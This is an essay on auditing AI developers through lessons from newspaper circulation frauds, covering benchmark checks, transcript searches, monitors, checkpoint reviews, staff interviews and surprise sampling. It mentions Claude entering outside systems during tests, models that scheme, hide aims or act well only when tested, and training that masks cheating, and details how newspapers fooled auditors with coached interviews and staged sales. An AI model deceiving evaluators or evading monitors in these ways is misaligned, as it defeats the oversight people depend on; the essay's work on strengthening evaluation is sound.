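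For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, which was scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten business days. The benchmark scores resemble a publisher's statement, and an evaluator could check them by sampling. If a tenth of the scores were wrong, rerunning 20 benchmarks chosen at random would reveal at least one wrong score nearly 90% of the time.

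METR (2026) again had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 later in September, and used five tasks. It named the two claims it was assessing: whether the new model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It also said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, which was helpful because readers could easily have assumed that it was.

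A repeated test can also mislead if the evaluator's setup differs from the developer's. OpenAI points out that a modern model's performance depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and helps it recover from mistakes. An evaluator with a poor harness might get a lower score and wrongly accuse the developer of exaggerating. The evaluator should therefore run the test both with the developer's harness, to check the claim, and with its own, to see how much the result depends on the setup.

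The evaluator also has to keep its questions secret, because developers who see them can train on them, which was the worry over FrontierMath. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing has to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's unpublished questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure computing environments so that neither side has to trust the other with its secrets.

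Keeping the questions secret does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might then behave well during the test and act differently in use. The ABC did not have this problem with its physical evidence, because an auditor's presence does not change the weight of newsprint. Apollo proposes giving evaluators deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

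### Logs and computing records

Developers keep transcripts of what their models do, and these are the nearest thing to a publisher's ledgers, but a search of them can miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

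Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged those with signs of internet access, which came to 9.2 million, or just under 2%, and Claude reviewed them. The company found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The first search failed because the list of transcripts was incomplete, so reading the listed ones more carefully would not have helped. An ABC auditor would have had the same trouble with a publisher that left some dealers off its list. Evaluators should ask how a developer compiled its list and compare it with a separate record, such as the log of every computing job. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing records for an outsider, which suggests that a request for evidence can be useful before the evaluator reads any of it.

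Random sampling works well for checking subscribers but is nearly useless for events this rare. If each incident filled one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 from the 481 million would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of the four. Someone has to search the whole set by machine. An evaluator can test the search by planting transcripts of known break-ins and counting how many the search finds, preferably without relying only on Claude to judge its own behavior.

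An auditor can also use logs to check whether a safeguard was running. According to a cybersecurity blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and raised its rating of a chemical and biological weapons risk as a result. If the gap meant that some requests were not screened, an auditor could have found it by comparing the number of requests served with the number screened.

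Evaluators can use computing records for a check similar to the newsprint one. Suppose a developer says that its monitoring system read all 50 million transcripts of its internal AI agents last month. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens each, the monitor must have processed 500 billion tokens. If records show only 300 billion, it read at most 60% of the material. The check can't detect a monitor that reads every transcript but misses the danger, just as the newsprint check can't detect dumped newspapers.

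The same records can reveal tests that a developer didn't report. Suppose a developer reports one run of a 500-question test, which uses about 10 million tokens. If the testing account used 270 million, the evaluator should ask about the other 26 runs. However, developers write these detailed logs themselves. A cloud company's bill comes from an outside party, like the mill's invoice, but it covers all of the developer's computing, and 26 extra test runs would be too small to notice in the total.

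### Examining the training run

Pressroom reports were valuable because staff wrote them as the work went on. Apollo Research wants something similar for AI training. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, but outsiders have usually tested only the last one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the last checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

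Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives another reason to examine checkpoints from earlier in training. A model that is scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, can escape detection in its final form if it chooses carefully when to act on those aims and its reasoning is too obscure to interpret. An earlier checkpoint may be less careful. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely enough to justify the work.

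The developer could most easily start by running the evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and sending back the transcripts. That protects the developer's secrets, but the evaluator cannot follow up on a strange answer, so direct access to the checkpoints is better. With more trust, the evaluator could inspect the training data. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

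Apollo also wants developers to keep a log of what went wrong in training and what they did about it. Suppose staff notice that a model is reasoning about how to cheat, and respond by training it on examples with nicer reasoning. This may remove the alarming words without stopping the cheating. One such correction may be sensible, but after fifty, innocent-looking reasoning is poor evidence that the model doesn't cheat. An evaluator would need the log to know how many corrections there had been. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much correction is too much.

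Apollo intends to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in promoting them. But it has a good answer to concerns about delay. An evaluator can study a training run while it is going on, whereas tests of the finished model delay its release.

### Interviewing staff

Evaluators already question developers' employees. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its models, it obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. For a second sabotage review in March 2026, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions and saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

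Such answers can explain a puzzling record, but they are less independent than the ABC's interviews with subscribers. The ABC chose the subscribers at random, and they had no reason to protect the newspaper. A developer's employee has a salary and perhaps shares to protect, and a company that selects the interviewees can avoid anyone who knows something awkward. Evaluators should choose at least some of the interviewees themselves and interview them in private.

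The number of interviews matters too. Suppose 5% of a developer's researchers know that an important safety test went badly. An evaluator who picks interviewees at random has a 54% chance of reaching at least one of those researchers with 15 interviews, about the number METR held for its autumn study of Anthropic, and a 95% chance with 60. The researcher would still have to be willing to talk.

### Tracing a claim to its evidence

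This access is of little use if nobody knows what the evaluator was trying to establish. Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluators, from September 2026, therefore take a claim-based approach, in which the evaluator starts from a specific statement by the developer and checks what supports it. OpenAI similarly thinks a useful evaluation report specifies which claim the test was designed to examine.

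In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends two questions she learned to ask about scientific papers: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? A filter's score on an agreed set of harmful requests supports a claim about similar requests, but it doesn't show that the model cannot help an attacker, who might split a request into harmless-looking pieces.

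Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) suits this approach because it divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, several with numbered parts. Some claims are much easier to audit than others, as four of them show.

| Claim by Anthropic | What an evaluator could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Repeated tests, and searches for deliberate underperformance | Whether a model could hide more than the tests can find |
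| Unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Training records and checkpoints | Whether earlier models are a good guide to this one |
| Catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated | The share of activity that monitors cover, and how many planted attempts they catch | Whether a real attempt would resemble the planted ones |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | The list of scenarios that staff considered | Whether there is a danger that nobody listed |

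An evaluator who works through such a list can identify exactly which claims lack enough evidence. This is more useful than a single verdict on the whole argument because the developer learns which evidence to improve and readers learn which parts to doubt. However, the developer writes the list and may omit claims it would rather not make. Evaluators need the freedom to add those claims, just as circulation auditors could examine returned copies even if the publisher didn't mention them.

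### How much assurance a check gives

Readers need to know how thoroughly an evaluator checked, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the company as a whole, including its security and its use of unreleased models.

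AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the company.

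The ABC never reached that standard with newspapers, although counting copies is far simpler than judging an AI company. Its audit report carried no grade, so an advertiser could not tell whether the auditor had only added up the publisher's records or had also checked them against the paper mill's invoices and what subscribers remembered. A published grade would have helped advertisers, and it would help readers of AI evaluations too, provided that it reflects the checks the evaluators did rather than the checks their contract allowed.

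Several companies have promised to let evaluators in, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the results are useful. An evaluator with permission to see every training log might read only three. The evaluator's report should list which records it requested, which it received and which it examined, and explain how it chose any samples. It should also give the conditions under which the finding stops being valid, since Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

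### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's models as of July did pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its success in training the models to have good aims.

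They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Perhaps their most serious criticism was that they were not confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A method that would rate the risk as low either way provides little evidence that it is low.

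A newspaper auditor could reach a similar position. If the records of returns are unreliable but the presses are too small to have printed many surplus copies, the auditor can accept that the publisher is not dumping 100,000 copies a day and still refuse to trust its records. The auditor would lose that assurance if the publisher bought a bigger press. AI evaluators could lose theirs as well, because developers train more capable models every few months.

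Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company later offered to embedded evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. METR's criticism of the report's reasoning is therefore fairly strong evidence, since METR needed only the document to assess that reasoning. Its agreement that risk was low is weaker evidence, because METR could not look for facts that Anthropic had left out.

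### Why a forecast has no newsprint invoice

An auditor can check a newspaper's claimed print run against mills' records of the paper they sold it, because every printed copy uses paper. There are no such records for a catastrophe that might happen next year, so an auditor who doubts the forecast has no independent total to compare it with.

Limited capability is the nearest substitute. If a model cannot carry out the steps that a disaster requires, it cannot cause that disaster, whatever its aims, just as a publisher cannot distribute copies it had no paper to print. METR relied on this kind of limit in October. But this check is failing just as models become capable enough to make it necessary. METR's hardest tasks had already failed to establish a limit for Mythos 5 in June, and the cybersecurity blogger reports that models now score too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the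 results to be informative.

Evaluators can break a forecast into parts and check each one, but the total also depends on how the parts are related. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 10% chance that it can hide them and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. If the three are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1%. But a model that is good at hiding its aims is probably also good at getting past safeguards. If each of the last two chances rises to 50% once the earlier conditions hold, the chance of disaster is 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. Evaluators cannot tell from the developer's records which calculation is right.

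People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Some forecasts can be checked quickly, and evaluators could record how accurate those are. A developer might predict how many planted sabotage attempts its monitors will miss next quarter, or whether its next model will complete a certain task. If it gives 90% confidence to each of 20 predictions and only 12 come true, readers should trust its other probabilities less. A good record would be weaker evidence for trusting them, because someone who judges common events well can still be badly wrong about rare ones.

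### Separating evidence from judgement

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues in a post on the forum LessWrong that people too often treat producing facts and analysing them as the same job. For example, testing whether a safeguard can withstand an attack produces a fact, while analysis is needed to decide what that fact implies about the risk of catastrophe. He says the two jobs may require very different skills, and he sees little advantage in having the people who test a company's computer security work for the organisation that writes the overall assessment. He criticises *Frontier AI Auditing*, among other papers, for failing to separate the two.

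The ABC's auditors both established the facts and drew conclusions from them. This caused no difficulty because the analysis mostly consisted of subtracting returns from the press run, which left little room for opinion. An AI forecast requires a good deal of opinion, and assigning the two jobs to different people would keep disputes about that opinion from discrediting the facts. An evaluator whose views on catastrophe strike some people as extreme could still have its test results accepted by all sides if someone else drew the conclusions.

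However, Shlegeris expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the relevant facts and companies to report the rest. One drawback is that the people who judge the evidence could end up, as METR did in October, reading a document that the company wrote about itself. They would also often be unable to show their reasons. Shlegeris calls a public conclusion that depends on unstated private facts "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. Such conclusions are already common. In METR's November study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, for example, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

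Analysts also have to decide what to assume when a company withholds something. A newspaper auditor can leave undocumented copies out of the total, which gives the publisher a reason to keep good records. An AI analyst who assumes the worst gives the company a similar reason to disclose more, but may lose credibility. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little about its security, and that some people at Google DeepMind then thought the ratings less believable.

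An evaluator could avoid this problem by always publishing two verdicts, one on what the developer's evidence supports and one on what the evaluator itself believes. METR came close to doing this with Anthropic's February report. It wrote that it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion based on the report alone, but that its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field had persuaded it not to. With two verdicts, the developer would get no credit for evidence it had not supplied, and readers would still get the evaluator's honest estimate.

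Separate teams make sense on these terms, as long as the analysts can request new evidence. If a claim depends on a monitor that nobody outside the company has tested, the analysts should be able to commission a test from another organisation and see the raw results. If the developer refuses, the analysts should publish the refusal next to the claim it affects.

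## How newspapers deceived their auditors, and what would have caught them

Between 2000 and 2004, managers at two newspapers owned by the same company got past the ABC's newsprint checks, revenue checks and interviews, largely because they knew in advance what the auditors would look at and whom they would question.

### Newsday and Hoy

The Tribune Company owned both Newsday and Hoy, a Spanish-language daily. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Former Employees and Contractors of Newsday and Hoy Plead Guilty* (2006), the nine included Louis Sito, a Newsday vice-president who had also been Hoy's publisher, and Robert Brennan, Newsday's circulation director. Slate reported that by August 2004 Newsday had admitted overstating its weekday circulation by 40,000 copies, or 7%, and Hoy had admitted overstating its circulation by 19%.

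The simplest method was to understate returns, the unsold copies that came back. Robert Garcia, a circulation manager, recorded fewer returns of Newsday than there were, and a Hoy distributor signed affidavits that left out thousands of returns a day. Staff also overstated the number of home subscribers. Former employees told Newsday's own reporters, whose work Slate drew on, that the circulation department started deliveries to people who hadn't ordered the paper, sometimes 1,000 or more at once, and ignored their calls asking it to stop. One former employee recalled delivering to a house that had burned down.

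In April 2002 the managers added sham purchases. Richard and John Faiella, brothers who ran a home-delivery business, began taking huge quantities of Newsday, supposedly for sale at shops and stands on Long Island, but dumped most of the copies. Newsday reimbursed the brothers for expenses they had never had, and its managers recorded the payments as ordinary distribution costs.

Hoy's managers made similar arrangements with distributors in other cities. The Hoy figures below come from a criminal complaint summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Former Employees of Newsday and Hoy Arrested* (2005). All three employees pleaded guilty to conspiracy the following year.

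| Paper and place | Daily copies claimed | Daily copies sold |
|---|---|---|
| Newsday, the Faiellas, weekdays | up to 30,000 | never more than 7,000 |
| Newsday, the Faiellas, Sundays | up to 50,000 | never more than 10,000 |
| Hoy, Chicago, 2003 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Hoy, Chicago, later in 2003 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Hoy, New Jersey, January 2004 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Hoy, Los Angeles, from late 2003 | 15,000 | about 5,000 |

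The newspapers needed false paperwork to support claims this large. Edward Smith, who retired from Newsday in 2002, stayed on as a consultant and dealt with the ABC for both papers. When Tribune's own auditors began reviewing the Chicago figures, Smith told a distributor to make up bills from nonexistent distributors, and the distributor opened accounts in their names. In New Jersey, Smith had a distributor fabricate records for the 3,000 copies it was destroying each day.

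Smith also prepared distributors for the auditors' interviews. Before an ABC interview, he and Newsday employees gave them a list of questions called an "agent interview questionnaire", and Smith told them how to answer.

In early 2004 the ABC's auditors began to doubt the Faiella figures. Smith and Brennan invited them to watch the papers being sold. Newsday's managers put street sellers at more than 100 places around Long Island and recruited customers, many of them Newsday employees, to each buy several copies every day of the visit. The auditors saw people paying for newspapers, and the fraud continued.

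Newsday began a new scheme during the investigation. Editor & Publisher reported that from 14 March to 25 April 2004, the paper secretly refunded contractors who bought copies and passed them on as free samples. One man bought about 5,000 copies a day and paid more than $25,000, which Newsday returned through credits and a check. The ABC later rejected 86% of the weekday copies that Newsday had reported as bulk sales to third parties in 2003 (10,457 of 12,165).

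### Why the records agreed

Newsday printed the copies that the Faiella brothers dumped, and the brothers paid for them, so the paper's newsprint use and revenue both matched the circulation it claimed. The interviews were coached too, so an auditor who checked one record against another would have found that they agreed.

The auditor could have found the fraud by subtracting what Newsday paid a distributor from what the distributor paid Newsday. If the Faiellas paid 30 cents a copy for 30,000 copies, Newsday would receive $9,000 a day. If it returned the price of the 23,000 dumped copies as false expenses, it would pay back $6,900 and keep $2,100, or 7 cents a copy. Honest distributors also receive fees, but one that got back three-quarters of what it paid would have stood out.

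There was also useful evidence outside the circulation department. If a copy weighed 200 grams, somebody had to dispose of 4.6 tonnes of unread newspapers every weekday. Thousands of households had reason to complain about papers they hadn't ordered, and a sample of their calls would have been better evidence of who had subscribed than the subscription list.

### Chicago and Dallas

The Chicago Sun-Times fraud was cruder and lasted longer. MediaPost's *Hollinger Discloses More Newspaper Circ 'Inflation,' Sets $27 Million Ad Comp Plan* reports that an inquiry by the paper's owner found the Sun-Times had overstated its weekday sales by an average of 2,814 copies in the year to March 1997. The overstatement reached 50,191 in the year to March 2003 and passed 70,000 the next year, although the ABC never included that last figure in an audit report. News On 6's *Chicago Sun-Times wrongly inflated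 its circulation numbers* reports that the paper threw away as many as 30,000 unsold copies a day and still counted them.

The slow start must have helped hide the fraud. Between 1997 and 2003 the overstatement grew by an average of about 8,000 copies a year, less than 2% of the paper's stated circulation of roughly 487,000. An auditor who compared each year's figure with the previous year's would have seen nothing odd, because the previous year's figure was also false. A publisher who starts cheating also finds it hard to stop. If real sales keep falling, the publisher has to invent more copies each year to hold the reported total steady, and stopping would mean reporting several years' decline at once.

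The Dallas Morning News had the smallest overstatement of the four papers. Slate put it at 5% on Sundays and 1.5% on weekdays over six months in 2003. An error of 1.5% is hard to catch by sampling, because the margin of error on 400 interviews would be almost as large, at about 1.2 percentage points. Dean Singleton, who then owned the rival Dallas Times Herald, had already sued the paper in the late 1980s for allegedly inventing circulation.

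### The Wall Street Journal Europe

The Wall Street Journal Europe's bulk sales are harder to judge, because the auditor had approved them. ABC UK investigated the contract of a consulting firm, Executive Learning Partnership (ELP), one of the companies that sponsored seminars for students and bought cheap copies for them. iMediaEthics' *Wall Street Journal Europe Publisher Resigns after Ethics Violation* cites reporting by the Journal that ELP bought 12,000 copies a day at one euro cent each. The contract accounted for about 16% of the paper's circulation, for €120 a day.

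In the autumn of 2010 ELP threatened to withhold €15,000 that it owed for its copies, and without the payment the paper couldn't count them. According to the Guardian, as summarised by Poynter (2011), the paper's publisher, Andrew Langhoff, then sent ELP money through other companies so that it could pay. The Journal's own reporters confirmed many of the details and found that bulk sales of all kinds made up a little over 46,000 of the paper's average circulation of 74,800 (Poynter, 2011). An ELP partner told them that the firm had done real work for the money but had been surprised when the paper asked it to invoice other organisations.

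Before the story broke, ABC UK had reviewed this scheme in 2009 and found it within the rules, and its audit of July to December 2010 had also found it in order, according to ABC UK's explanation reproduced in InPublishing's *Statement*. Dow Jones said it had shared the ELP agreement with ABC UK at the time, according to Poynter's *WSJ Europe says ABC audit clears them in paid circulation deal* (2012).

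Both statements can be true without settling whether the side payments cancelled the agreed price, which met the rules. ABC UK could only judge this if it knew about the payments. Even after the newspapers described them, it found no clear evidence of a breach, so this was not a proven fraud like Newsday's. But the 2009 approval gave advertisers little protection against what happened in 2010. ABC UK could have required a senior officer to sign a list of every payment to a bulk buyer, including payments made through other companies. AI evaluators who approve a developer's written safety procedure face the same problem until they check whether managers later granted exceptions.

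### Who found the frauds

Morton wrote in 2004 that an ABC audit discovered the inflated circulation at Newsday and Hoy. But Slate wrote that the ABC had found none of the recent frauds, and that a lawsuit by four advertisers in February 2004 seemed to have alerted Newsday. Newsday insisted that it had found the problem independently of the lawsuit.

The Justice Department had testimony from people who took part in the fraud, and its account mostly supports Slate. Its 2006 release states that auditors from both Tribune and the ABC began looking closely at the Faiella programme after public allegations of fraud, including the advertisers' complaint. The 2005 release describes the ABC as having "reopened" its audit, which suggests it had already examined the figures and accepted them. The ABC's auditors did important work, as Morton said, but they did most of it after someone else had raised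 the alarm.

The advertisers may have had help from inside, perhaps from a former employee or an unhappy distributor. According to Slate, their lawsuit alleged that the circulation department changed its numbers with a computer system called "Fudge ABC", a name the advertisers are unlikely to have known on their own.

Morton, Slate and Fitzgerald (writing later in Editor & Publisher) all credit the new publisher, John Cruickshank, with discovering the Chicago fraud. The gap he noticed in the revenue must have been large. If dealers paid 25 cents a copy, 50,000 nonexistent weekday sales would leave the paper more than $3 million short over a year. The ABC had access to prices and sales records, yet its yearly audits missed the fraud. Unlike the auditors, a new publisher could see all the accounts, and he would rather blame his predecessors for the false figures than become responsible for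 them. Slate does not identify who discovered the smaller fraud in Dallas.

In Europe, the first to complain was an insider, Gert Van Mol, a circulation employee who had helped negotiate the ELP side deals. He emailed Dow Jones executives about them in 2010. Dow Jones later said it was already investigating him over his own business dealings. Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ Backs Up The Guardian on European Scandal* (2011) reports his reply that the investigation began only after he complained, and that he lost his job the following month. Langhoff resigned months after Van Mol's emails, and only after the Guardian began asking questions.

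These cases don't show how often routine audits deterred or caught other frauds, because undiscovered frauds can't be counted. But the ABC's auditors went to Newsday every year and were not the first to raise the alarm.

### Assuming that fraud is possible

Before 2004 the ABC "verified" publishers' numbers, according to John Payne, its communications chief. Verifying a number means looking for supporting documents and accepting the number if they agree with it. This catches mistakes and careless lies, but Payne admitted to Editor & Publisher, in a remark that Slate quotes, that "if there is a real concerted effort to cheat, it can work."

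In July 2004 the ABC adopted a standard from the accounting profession called "Assumption of Fraud in Audits". When deciding how much to check, its auditors now had to assume that fraud was possible at every publication, even those with a clean history. The ABC told Saba that it would add "discovery-level confirmation" of subscribers and newsstand sales to its existing procedures. This probably meant discovery sampling, in which auditors take a large enough sample that it is likely to include at least one false item. For example, if 2% of a paper's subscriptions are false, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

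Newsday's case shows why the rule about clean histories was wise. Slate pointed out that the paper had reported 15 half-yearly circulation increases in a row while most of the industry was flat or shrinking. An auditor who relied on past results would have checked Newsday less closely, even though that record was a reason to check it more closely.

Harding had a point that forensic audits, which actively search for fraud, were unrealistic. One resident auditor for each of the ABC's nearly 1,400 newspapers, at $33,000 a year, would have cost about $46 million in salaries alone. Even if every paper had paid the top fee of $8,800, the ABC would have collected only about $12 million. But the ABC could have made deception much harder with a few days' work at each large paper.

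### The value of surprise

Suppose a newspaper claims to sell through 100 outlets and 10 of them are fake. An auditor picks 20 at random and visits them without warning. The chance that the first outlet is real is 90/100. If it is, the chance that the second is also real is 89/99, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a 9.5% chance that every outlet visited is real, so the auditor has about a 90% chance of finding at least one fake.

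Suppose the auditor sends the publisher the list of 20 a week ahead. On average, two of the fakes will be on it. The publisher has to put a seller and some customers at only those two, and the auditor reports 20 successful visits. Without the list, the publisher would have to keep all ten fake outlets running every day.

| Fake outlets among 100 | 10 surprise visits | 20 surprise visits | 40 surprise visits |
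|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% | 93% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% | over 99% |

The percentages are the chances of finding at least one fake. They are low when there are only a few fakes, and a publisher might prefer one enormous false account to ten small ones, as Newsday did with the Faiellas. An auditor can address this by making visits more likely for outlets that claim larger sales.

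An unannounced visit would probably have exposed the fraud on Long Island. If the Faiellas had sold 30,000 copies a day at 100 places, each seller would have sold 300, or 60 an hour over a five-hour morning. Real sales of 7,000 would mean 14 an hour, and an auditor watching from across the road could have told the difference in an hour. Newsday would have needed 230 customers buying 100 copies each, every day, to fake the other 23,000 sales. It could gather a crowd for a visit it had arranged, but it could hardly have done so every day for a year.

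Twenty such visits, at five a day, take one auditor four days. At the salary the ABC was offering, that is about $530 plus travel, much less than a large paper's yearly fee. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Newsday and Hoy Agree to Resolve Criminal Inquiry* (2007) lists regular field-testing of distributors among the reforms the two papers later adopted. They also gave their finance departments shared responsibility for preparing the circulation figures.

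### Samples and questions a developer can't prepare for

An embedded evaluator can make surprise checks more easily than the ABC could, because it already has staff in the building. Suppose a developer says it monitors the AI agents in all 100 of its internal projects, but nobody has turned the monitoring on in 10 of them. An evaluator who checks 20 projects at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10, provided nobody knows in advance which 20 will be checked. Advance notice can spoil the check even at an honest company, because conscientious engineers will fix gaps before an inspection.

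Like a publisher filing its statement, the developer should commit to its claim, and to a complete list of records, before the evaluator draws the sample. If the records are digital, the developer can hand over a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anybody alters them. When the evaluator later draws its sample, it can recompute the hash to check whether the records have changed. This doesn't help if the records were false from the start, but it stops the developer from altering them undetected once it knows what the evaluator wants to see.

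Contracts therefore need a clause that lets the evaluator ask for records or visit a team at short notice. A developer may reasonably object that a visit during a security emergency would get in the way. The contract could let the developer postpone a few visits a year, as long as the evaluator reports each postponement. Without those conditions, developers would routinely put off awkward requests.

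Evaluators should publish the standards they apply but keep their specific questions secret. Distributors need to know that a returned copy doesn't count as sold, but not that an auditor will ask on Tuesday how many copies came back last Friday. The best questions have answers that evaluators can check elsewhere. An evaluator might ask two members of a monitoring team, separately, which alerts they investigated last Thursday, and compare their answers with each other and with the log. Smith could coach a distributor on ten standard questions, but would have struggled to prepare several people for questions he had never seen. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so evaluators should vary the form and timing of their tests.

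Smith's job also shows why evaluators need direct access to staff. He was the ABC auditors' contact, and he knew what they doubted, whom they would interview and when. If evaluators can reach staff only through a contact, that person can choose the witnesses and warn them. Most contacts will be honest, and any company will want one who can find documents and explain the jargon, but evaluators should also have the staff directory and be free to write to anyone in it.

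### The dismissals at OpenAI

A liaison may also get into trouble for being too open with the evaluators. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for that investigation. On 1 October 2026, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety employees: Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

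OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI wrote in an internal memo it shared with NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

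The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), from the broadcaster ABC News, reports that the researchers' joint letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email. She said she had received that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, without success.

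Other reported evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete themselves. People might use disappearing messages to leak information, or just to discuss a sensitive subject carefully. To judge, an outsider would need to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI these questions in a letter on 29 October.

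OpenAI had good reason to control what information its employees shared outside the company, since details of an unreleased model or a recent attack could help a rival or a hacker. The researchers might have broken a rule while believing they were doing their jobs. Whatever OpenAI's motive, its other employees saw an evaluator's main contact lose his job and heard him say that nobody had put the reason in writing. Korbak's successor will probably be more careful, and METR could get answers that are accurate but leave out whatever it didn't think to ask. The three said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

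The company could have shown its evidence in confidence to somebody both sides trusted, such as a retired judge. That would have protected its secrets and let employees learn whether talking to an evaluator was dangerous.

### A protected channel for insiders

A large fraud has many insiders who know where to look. At Newsday they included managers, distributors, drivers and the employees who posed as customers. Suppose 50 people know about a deception and each has a 2% chance of telling the auditor. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If a safe way to report raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one tells rises to 92%. If a public dismissal lowers each person's chance to 0.5%, it falls to 22%. In practice people don't decide independently, because they all hear about the same dismissal, so one case can deter many of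 them at once.

A useful channel would let employees contact the evaluator directly, on equipment the developer doesn't own. The contract should list what any employee may disclose through it. The list should include confidential material that bears on a claim under audit and exclude anything the evaluator doesn't need, such as the model's files. The evaluator would keep a copy of every message and owe the company a duty of secrecy. An employee who had shared only permitted material could then prove it, which is impossible when messages are automatically deleted, and a company could prove a real leak.

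Protection against retaliation is harder to design, because a developer isn't supposed to know who has used the channel. The developer could be required to give the evaluator written reasons for every dismissal from a team under audit. The evaluator could then compare the names with its own records and take any suspicious case to the board without telling managers who had reported what. Official contacts like Korbak need a stronger rule, since everybody knows who they are. A developer should have to inform the independent directors before it disciplines an official contact for anything they said to an evaluator.

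The channel should be open to people who took part in the deception. Van Mol had helped to arrange the payments he complained about, and the distributors who knew most about Newsday's false sales were being paid for them. Some of these people will report a colleague out of spite or to save themselves, so an evaluator should treat a tip as a reason to investigate and never as a finding. The ABC would have known which outlets to visit first if it had received a single message naming the Faiellas.

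## Auditing the measuring system: ad impressions and audience ratings

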